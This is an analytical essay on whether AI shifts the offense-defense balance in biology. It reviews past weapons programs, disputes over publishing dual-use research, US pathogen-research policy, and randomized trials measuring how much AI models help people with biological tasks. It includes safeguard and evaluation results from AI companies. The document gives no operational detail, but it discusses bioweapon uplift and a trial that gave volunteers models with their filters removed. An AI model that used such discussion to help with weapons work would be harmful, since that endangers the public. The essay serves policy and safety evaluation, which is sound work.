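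She blames the way the program was organized. Secrecy kept facilities from learning from one another, and political officials interfered in scientific decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of the book, some scientists told her that colleagues had falsified results to avoid punishment for slow progress. Scientists in the American program could talk freely to colleagues inside and outside it, but military and political leaders disagreed about whether the weapons were useful and gave them low priority. After almost three decades, the armed forces still had no biological weapon that suited their needs.

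Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debated Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. Two smaller state programs in the book failed for related reasons. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists, and the head of South Africa's program used its resources to enrich himself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the Biological Weapons Convention contributed to such failures even without inspections, because it drove programs into secrecy, and secret programs tend to be badly organized and do bad science.

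Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, offers a closer comparison because it tried both biological and chemical weapons at about the same time. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. The cult's biological attacks failed, but its chemists made the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two sarin attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

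Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons programs had the same motive, money and leaders, so the difference in their results probably came from what each kind of work demanded. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, attributed much of it to the biological work's greater need for tacit knowledge. Leaders also hurt the cult's efforts by exaggerating the progress of their own projects to please its founder. The Japanese police were "remarkably lax", but their occasional pressure still made the cult shelve its weapons work several times. Aum made its sarin before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so its success is weaker evidence about what a similar group could do under today's controls.

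AI might matter in a case like Aum's biological effort, where good advice could replace some of the missing experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts this, arguing in a podcast described by George Mason University (2024) that new tools, including AI, do not remove the expertise barrier because they demand new expertise. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, report that AI systems can already supply some tacit knowledge. Both views mainly concern expertise, but Aum was also held back by leaders who misled one another and by fear of the police.

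Talk about weapons can also affect whether groups want them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants governments to stress how hard these weapons are to make.

### Smallpox

Microbiology also led to the eradication of smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against the disease in 1967, the last natural case occurred in 1977, and the organization declared it eradicated in 1980. The Soviet Union had proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated large amounts of vaccine in the same decades that its weapons scientists were working on smallpox.

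The smallpox eradication campaign had several advantages over the weapons programs. Its staff could share what they learned across borders and report failures openly, and almost every government wanted them to succeed. But as in the weapons programs, discovery was not the bottleneck. Edward Jenner tested the first smallpox vaccine in 1796, and it took another 184 years to eradicate the disease, partly because health workers had to reach people in every country where it remained. Better vaccines helped, but so did money, trained staff and political agreement.

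After smallpox was eradicated, countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today have no immunity. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold official stocks of the virus. Protection against a deliberate release now depends on guarding those stocks and on being able to make and distribute vaccine quickly.

### Materials

Governments control exports of only a small share of the world's materials. In 1974, according to Asterisk, exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear items that they would sell only under international safeguards, and they later added voluntary guidelines on other sensitive exports. Similar agreements cover some metals, fibers and other materials used in missiles and advanced weapons.

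Most materials research has no direct connection with these lists. A better battery or a lighter alloy eventually reaches both sides, and a state that can use it in a weapon can usually also use it in armor or sensors. The main exception is a substitute for something that an opponent can cut off. During the First World War, Germany needed Chilean nitrates for explosives and fertilizer, and the British blockade stopped its imports. German factories replaced much of the supply with nitrates made from synthetic ammonia, which came from Haber's earlier research. No comparable discovery has replaced fissile material in nuclear bombs, which is one reason nuclear controls have lasted.

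### Has the balance ever changed much?

An essay posted on several online forums makes the much broader claim that the offense-defense balance hardly changes even when technology does. Its main evidence is a chart of deaths in war per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. The essay also notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable change in the frequency or damage of biological attacks, and that computing became about ten million times cheaper without giving hackers or defenders a decisive advantage.

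One proposed explanation for the stable balance between attack and defense is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier doesn't clearly help one party over another. On this view, people who expect AI to upset the balance need strong evidence.

Readers of the essay replied that deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns made defense very strong, yet the death rate was among the highest on the chart. War deaths may depend mostly on how many losses a government will accept before it gives up. People also adjust to the balance, for example by keeping valuable things only where they can protect them. Online commerce exists partly because modern encryption gave defenders a large advantage, and a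 count of successful attacks would not show that change.

Averages can also hide rare catastrophes. The death rate on the chart ordinarily moves between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year. An event that killed one person in every hundred, once in 600 years, would add fewer than 2 to the average over that period. A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 45% chance of avoiding it for 80 years, roughly as long as nuclear weapons have existed. And nobody could have drawn the chart if a war had destroyed the society that kept the records.

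The sequencing example has a different weakness. Sequencing was unaffordable for almost everyone until recently, so only the last part of the fall in cost could have changed who used it. It also reads genomes rather than making anything, and the Soviet and Aum cases suggest that a lack of such information did not hold attackers back. Defenders did benefit, since vaccine developers began working from the new coronavirus's genome almost as soon as Chinese scientists published it in January 2020. The absence of more attacks is therefore weak evidence about technologies that would ease an attacker's actual bottleneck.

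The idea that every attacker is also a defender fits states better than terrorists, who may have no territory or population to protect. Even among states, institutions can provide stability. Nuclear weapons gave attackers an overwhelming advantage against cities, yet deaths in war did not rise after 1945. Deterrence, alliances, inspections and control of fissile material probably all contributed, and perhaps luck did too. The essay's chart cannot show whether a technology left the balance between attack and defense unchanged or was dangerous but governments worked hard to contain it.

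### How much a few cases can show

Past weapons programs are good evidence against simple predictions. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet production site in Kazakhstan, concluded that success depended on more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. One well-documented program that struggled despite having all four is enough to show this.

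Past programs are poor evidence about how likely future attacks are. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters mailed to American news organizations and politicians in 2001. The letters killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, who died before any trial. If that is right, a trained individual succeeded where an untrained group had failed, but two cases can't establish a rule. Undiscovered efforts may also differ from the known ones. The Soviet biological program, despite its size, remained mostly hidden from American intelligence until 1989.

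Whether a program failed also depends on what counts as failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. In the roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans objected that a program can disappoint its generals and still be extremely dangerous. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Hymans thought it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown toward the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that it was an accident involving an agent still under development. That is true, but it does not reduce the number of people the release might have killed.

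Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, pointed out that the Soviet program was too badly run to be a good test of what newer biology could do for a better organized one. He also asked why, if these weapons are so hard to make, would-be makers shouldn't be left to waste their efforts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected the idea because "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another." Her answer on AI assumes that the new tools will still require expertise that their users lack, which only experiments with current systems can test.

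## What came of past decisions to publish or withhold dual-use research

Scientists sometimes have to decide whether to publish a result before anyone knows how much it would help an attacker. Physicists faced this decision over uranium in 1939, cryptographers over a new kind of code in 1977 and virologists over bird flu in 2011. Each time, some people feared that publishing would help an enemy, while others thought that withholding the work would fail or do more harm than publishing it.

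### Fission, 1939–1940

By early 1939, physicists knew that uranium atoms could split, and several teams were racing to learn whether one split could set off others in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, feared that German scientists would use the answer to build a bomb. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results.

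In March, Szilard met Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi in Washington to discuss papers already on their way to *Physical Review*. Szilard and Teller wanted to withhold them. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority. Within a day or two they learned that Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had published similar work. Joliot refused to stop publishing, and the Americans then published too. By the end of April, two groups of German scientists had alerted their government to the possible uses of a chain reaction.

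Self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* in Physics Today. By then Germany had overrun much of Europe, and American physicists had set up a committee to which journal editors could send sensitive papers. Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, agreed to delay a paper in 1940, but complained that he saw no principle behind the secrecy when newspapers had just covered related work. *Physical Review* did not publish two letters from the discoverers of plutonium until after the war, according to *Secrets*, Bernstein's review of a history of nuclear secrecy. Time reported during the war that the journal had gone from two issues a month to one because physicists had so little new research they could publish.

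The effect of the silence is uncertain. Germany never came close to a bomb, and some historians think the missing papers delayed its scientists, but the German project also had little money and low priority. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing, inferred that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Soviet spies then obtained much of the unpublished research.

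Secrecy was also hard to end. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to release the withheld papers. In 1946 a group of physicists submitted a book to a publisher, insisting that any physicist could work out its contents from the US government's published account and the open literature. They still ran into trouble over what the law allowed, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

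### Public-key cryptography, 1976–1982

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which is needed to read it. Two strangers can therefore communicate securely without first exchanging a secret.

Until then, governments had done most research on codes. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that open research would severely hamper its intelligence work. The researchers expected businesses to need encryption as they came to depend on computers (Corrigan-Gibbs, *Keeping Secrets*, 2014).

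In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that talks at one of its conferences might break export laws. The institute held the conference anyway. Hellman presented his students' papers himself, so that the university would back them in any legal case. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

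In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, warned publicly that unrestrained discussion of cryptology could seriously damage intelligence gathering. Decades later he had changed his mind. In an interview quoted in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), he said he should have been more interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

People who argue for openness often cite public-key cryptography, partly because two groups made the same discovery and handled it differently. Cryptographers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had the basic idea in 1970 and practical versions within a few years, but they kept the work secret until 1997, so until then it protected nobody outside government. The published version became the basis for billions of secure banking and commercial transactions online, according to the US Department of Defense's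 *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

Public-key cryptography was itself a defense. Companies could use the published paper to start building protection, and it didn't help eavesdroppers read messages because security depends on keeping the private key secret, not the method. Publication also let outsiders look for mistakes. Martin Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle proposed an early public-key system that another cryptographer broke in 1982, before many people relied on it.

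The BBC's *Geeks v government* suggests that silencing the academics might have prevented the internet as we know it. A delay seems more likely, since GCHQ's earlier discovery shows that others could reach the same idea. Openness also helped criminals and hostile governments, who now use strong encryption too. The NSA objected partly because it was an attacker itself, and half of its job was reading other countries' messages.

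The decision to publish is harder when the weakness is in a code that people already use, because attackers can exploit it until everyone has switched to something else. The weaknesses that AI systems found in 2026 were of this kind.

### Bird flu, 2011–2017

In late 2011, two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, reported making H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. They wanted to learn whether the virus might evolve naturally to cause a pandemic. Critics feared that someone would copy the work or that a virus would escape from a laboratory.

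In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that two journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not enforce this, but the journals waited, and in January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the attendees, mostly flu specialists, favored full publication after a delay. They concluded that there was no practical way to give the missing details only to those who needed them.

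In March the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers and hearing new information about the risks and the possible benefits for disease monitoring. It voted unanimously to support publishing the American paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the Dutch one. The Dutch government required the Dutch researchers to get an export license before sending their paper to the journal, and granted one. Both papers appeared in full by June.

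The dispute then moved from publication to funding. On the day the board began its March meeting, the US government announced a policy for reviewing dual-use research on dangerous agents. Officials could classify the research or stop funding it if milder measures were not enough (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The researchers ended their voluntary halt in January 2013, and the government added funding rules a month later. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reports that these rules pleased many people but left some advocates of tougher oversight unhappy.

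In October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it issued new rules for deciding which experiments to fund. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, scientists associated with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, called the principles behind the rules reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

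No known attack has used the 2012 papers, and there is no clear evidence that they prevented an outbreak. Supporters say such work shows health officials which changes in wild viruses to watch for, but officials must then find those changes and make vaccines, which takes far longer than reading a paper.

### US policy since 2025

On May 5, 2025, the day before new rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered a stricter policy on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. The White House science office had 120 days to write it. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ended or suspended support for the affected projects. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied. The office missed its deadline by more than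 ten months, and Reason (2025) quoted a former NIH adviser who saw no practical reason for the delay.

On July 28, 2026, the government finally released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20. The policy ends federal funding for research that makes any biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, if the results could seriously harm society. One of the seven is re-creating an extinct agent. The funding ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Earlier rules applied to particular lists of agents or to those that might cause a pandemic.

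A single independent body must review research that might fall under the ban, and should normally decide within 90 days. Scientists whose work unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

The White House's high-risk life sciences policy does little about publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of such papers but gives nobody the power to block one. It also can't stop privately funded work, which would take a new law. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains legal to fund unless it involves a country or institution on a US list of concern. The policy applies once a project plans to make or modify the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI and biology,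 but the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

Scientists disagree about the U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research. The American Society for Microbiology warned in its *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) that the policy's broad categories would impede responses to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. About half of the 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). This suggests the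 pause affected some work with little potential to start a pandemic.

NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps those projects on hold until the agency issues its own guidance and the review body is set up. The policy gives agencies until November 17 to issue this guidance in one passage and until mid-January 2027 in another. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the projects as paused.

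### What differed between the cases

| | Could defenders act on the result? | How soon would others find it? | Who could enforce restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Barely, since it offered no protection against a bomb | Within weeks, in several countries | Nobody in 1939; journal editors from 1940 |
| Public-key cryptography | Yes, by building it into products | GCHQ already had | Nobody, since the government never tested its export laws |
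| Bird flu | Partly and slowly, through monitoring and vaccines | Two teams already had | Funders and Dutch export officials |

In all three cases, other groups soon had the result too. This made voluntary restraint fragile in 1939, because a single team could end it by publishing. The wartime system worked better because it covered nearly all American journals and most physicists by then agreed with its aim. US funding rules apply to most academic biologists in the country but not to foreign governments or private companies.

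The table also shows why cryptography is a poor guide to the other two cases. Defenders could use the cryptographic discovery directly, and millions eventually did, but knowledge of fission gave nobody a defense against nuclear weapons.

### For and against openness

The main argument for openness is that there are many defenders and a discoverer can't know all of them, such as the hospital that needs a warning or the programmer who will spot the mistake in a new code. Secrecy also makes science worse, as it did in the Soviet biological weapons program. According to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996), the Academies' 1982 review concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would slow American science enough to weaken the country's security.

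The case for withholding research starts with response time. If an attacker can use a result within days and defenders need years to produce a vaccine or replace old equipment, publication helps the attacker first, and it may help nobody else if there is no remedy. Publication is also irreversible, whereas scientists can release a withheld paper later, which is a reason for caution when the harm could be very large. But delay has drawbacks too, and physicists' experience after 1945 suggests that research can stay secret after the reasons for secrecy are gone.

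Software security has a compromise between publishing and withholding, in which a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainers privately and publishes after they have had time to write a patch. This works because the maintainers are easy to identify and can fix the problem. The 2012 attempt to share the flu results selectively failed partly because so many health officials and scientists in different countries had a claim to see them. Giving vetted users earlier access to powerful AI models is a newer version of the same idea.

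The record cannot settle the argument, because nobody sees the attacks that secrecy prevented or, except in rare cases like GCHQ's, the defenses it delayed. The known disputes are also an unusual sample, since they exclude any result that scientists quietly and successfully withheld. In biology, even the absence of attacks after publication is uncertain evidence, because an attack may have gone undetected, as speakers stressed at a June conference described in the Pandora Report (2026).

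AI is likely to change how soon others find a result. If an attacker's AI system can reproduce a discovery within weeks, withholding the paper delays the attacker by only those weeks, and defenders who have not read it lose the same time to prepare. In software, this is a reason to tell maintainers at once and patch quickly. In biology, it makes controlling publications less useful than controlling materials and laboratories, because an attacker would still have to do the physical work.

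## Trials of how much AI helps people with biological tasks

Several groups have tried to measure how much AI helps with the practical work behind a biological attack by giving volunteers written or laboratory tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. One group may use the internet but no AI, and the other may use both. Researchers assign the groups at random because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. The group without AI has internet access because much of what an AI system can explain is already online.

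Before the trial starts, the researchers register the outcome that will count as success. Otherwise they could report whichever result they liked best afterwards. The people who grade the work should not know who used AI.

If 5 of 50 people succeed with the internet and 10 of 50 succeed with AI, the success rate is twice as high with AI, but chance could produce the same gap when so few people succeed. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such trials. Here the interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.4 times the internet group's rate, so AI might have been slightly harmful, useless or a great help. Such a difference is "not statistically significant", which means that chance could explain it, not that AI made no difference.

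*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that in trials of AI, people in the internet group may secretly use AI and companies may update a model halfway through the study. Researchers also use the word "uplift" differently, some for any improvement that comes from AI and others only for help with harmful tasks.

### Planning exercises in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first controlled experiments, run by the research institute RAND. Fifteen small teams acted as attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of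 plans made with and without AI did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise with 100 people and its GPT-4 model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI improved the accuracy of their answers mildly at most, and not significantly. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that policymakers should treat both studies as guides for better research, not as conclusive. Fifteen teams can reveal only a very large effect, and AI models have improved greatly since 2023, so the two exercises are now mainly useful as a baseline.

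### A laboratory trial of novices

Almost all the early studies tested writing and planning. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a series of standard tasks that together resemble part of more dangerous work. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

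Hong and colleagues gave 77 participants the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the AI users (5.2%) and five of the others (6.6%) did so. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

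That interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7% to about 12%. The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect some people expected, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

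There were also signs of modest help. AI users tended to get further before they stopped. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On one task, AI users did significantly better among people who attended nearly every session, but not among everyone who had started. Researchers who make many such comparisons should expect a few to look significant by chance.

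Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Experts had expected a bigger effect. Before the result was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to help.

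Such trials are slow compared with AI development. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), said that it cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year. AI companies launched four new leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. He proposed running such a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release.

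### What AI companies report

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of how much AI helps people with biological tasks. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 drew on this trial and several other tests. Anthropic had no proof that the model had made anyone more dangerous, but it could not rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help. It therefore released the model under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, which include filters against dangerous biological requests and tighter security for the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models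 in 2025 because their tests could not exclude such help.

The trials in Anthropic's more recent system cards use trained people. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic recruited PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defense and gave them 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure that had already been published. Graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, and their protocols were significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet. But Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one still had two of the mistakes.

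The same results show how noisy small trials are. People who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6 fatal mistakes on average, while people who used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial made 5.6. Opus 4.6 probably didn't give worse advice, because each group had ten people and those in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody chose 4.

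Anthropic distinguishes between models that can help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (CB-1) and models that can replace the rare expert talent needed to make a new one (CB-2). In June 2026 it put Claude Mythos 5 in CB-1 but not CB-2, while calling this judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources. In September Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty. It limited direct access to that model to vetted users, and kept its existing biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the related model for the general public. In an outside review of the September decision, MCNAIR asked Anthropic for larger tests with human participants and for independent assessments of the risk.

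In a much bigger trial run by Amazon, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with a little relevant education to write attack plans in four domains, 139 of them in biology. Some used only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

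By that test, AI gave no material uplift in biology. Experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology work as containing expert-level instruction, so good advice from a model did not by itself make people's plans much better. The model exceeded the threshold in one domain outside biology. Amazon then changed its training and filters, repeated the test, and found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

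### Why the results differ

Another study from the same year seems at first to conflict with the lab trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

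| Study | Participants | AI models | Kind of work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | 2023 | Written plans | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly mid-2025 | Questions and computer tasks | About four times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Hands-on laboratory work | No significant difference in completion |
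| Gupta and colleagues | 139 non-experts in biology | One unreleased model | Written plans | No material uplift |
| Anthropic | 28 PhD-level biologists | Early 2026 | Written protocol | Significantly better, but none complete |

The most useful comparison is between Zhang and Hong. Both studied novices using AI models of about the same age, so most of the gap between their results probably comes from the difference in tasks. An AI system can answer a written question directly, and the person only has to copy the answer. In a laboratory, the person must also understand the advice, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. The measures also differ, and four times as many correct answers would not mean four times as many completed experiments, even if answering questions were the only difficulty.

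The AI alone also often did better than Zhang's participants did with its help, which suggests that they could have used it better. Hong and colleagues suspect the same of their own participants, who may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong. Trained people can judge answers better, which may partly explain why Anthropic's biologists gained from AI. However, they worked on paper and with a newer model, so these trials can't show how much of their gain came from training.

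The age of the models may matter as much as the people using them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the conversations that Active Site's participants had with AI. They report that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Some of the difficulty that observers had blamed on inexperience was therefore due to bad advice. They argue that a repeat of the trial could find that AI helps more. But they tested the models' answers, not what people do with them, and better answers have previously led to surprisingly little improvement in laboratory work.

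### Has the risk already risen?

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI can already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon. They think safety assessments create false reassurance by relying too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge. They cite a lone extremist who completed difficult technical work without specialist training, and argue that words can convey much of what makes such projects succeed. They also held long conversations with three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for sensitive biological work.

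Jia, Bostock, Mak and several SecureBio colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

The laboratory trial is the best available evidence against the view that accurate guidance is enough. The 77 people with AI had eight weeks and stronger models than those of 2024, but they did no better than the people without it. Brent and McKelvey relied on conversations with models, which are evidence of what a model can write, and did not measure whether novices could act on it. The randomized trial therefore deserves more weight on the narrow question of how much AI helped novices in mid-2025.

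The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were paid volunteers who worked four hours a day, and someone determined to carry out an attack may be more persistent. Hong and colleagues also write that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. However, the trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

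Five people also finished the core tasks using only the internet. This somewhat supports the claim that inexperience is a weak barrier, but not the claim that AI has lowered it. The two camps disagree more about how long the 2025 result will hold than about the result itself, and only repeating the trial with current models would settle that. In early November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as yet to be done.

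### The missing trials on the defensive side

The offense-defense balance depends on what AI does for both sides. Medical researchers run randomized trials of AI, including a large Swedish one on breast cancer screening, and have had a standard for reporting them, CONSORT-AI, since 2020. These trials show whether AI helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, but they provide little evidence about how quickly a country would notice an unusual outbreak or produce a vaccine against it.

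Very few published trials, if any, seem to have given AI to some outbreak investigators or vaccine developers and withheld it from others. The biological uplift trials therefore cover only the attackers' side and can't show whether AI is helping attackers or defenders more.

The existing trials provide a few hints about defenders. Most people who work on vaccines and outbreaks are trained, so if AI helps trained people more than novices, defenders have an advantage over untrained attackers. Hong and colleagues contrast their result with recent demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers. But faster laboratory work would not shorten a vaccine's human trials.

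A defensive trial should be easier to run than the ones above because the organizers would not have to disguise a dangerous task as a harmless one. Researchers could give teams of public health workers the early records of a past outbreak, let half the teams use AI, and measure how soon each team identified the cause. The shortage of defensive trials probably has more to do with who pays for trials, since AI companies and biosecurity funders want to know about misuse.

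### From novices to other attackers

A trial of novices provides little evidence about states, which can hire experts. AI would matter to a state if it made experts faster or gave them ideas they would not otherwise have had. METR notes that trials of expert teams on new problems will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no agreed way to score original research. Anthropic's trials with biologists come closest, but they are small and test only written work.

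Small groups of trained people with some money fall between novices and states. They may be able to use AI advice that a novice would misunderstand, which makes them more worrying than the laboratory trial suggests. No large published trial has tested such people in a laboratory.

Rare successes are hard to study because a small trial will probably include none. Suppose that one novice in 10,000 could complete a dangerous project without AI and one in 1,000 could with it. AI would make success ten times as likely, but a trial with 77 AI users would still have a 93% chance of seeing no successes among them. Researchers would need many thousands of participants to detect the change. They can instead test easier tasks, as Active Site did, but they must then guess how success on those tasks relates to success on a dangerous project.

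Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who made such a guess. The forecasters imagined that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished the core tasks in a repeat of the trial. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. The risk might rise less than fivefold partly because better laboratory skills do not give anyone a motive to attack.

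## What AI discovery has produced in medicine, chemistry and materials

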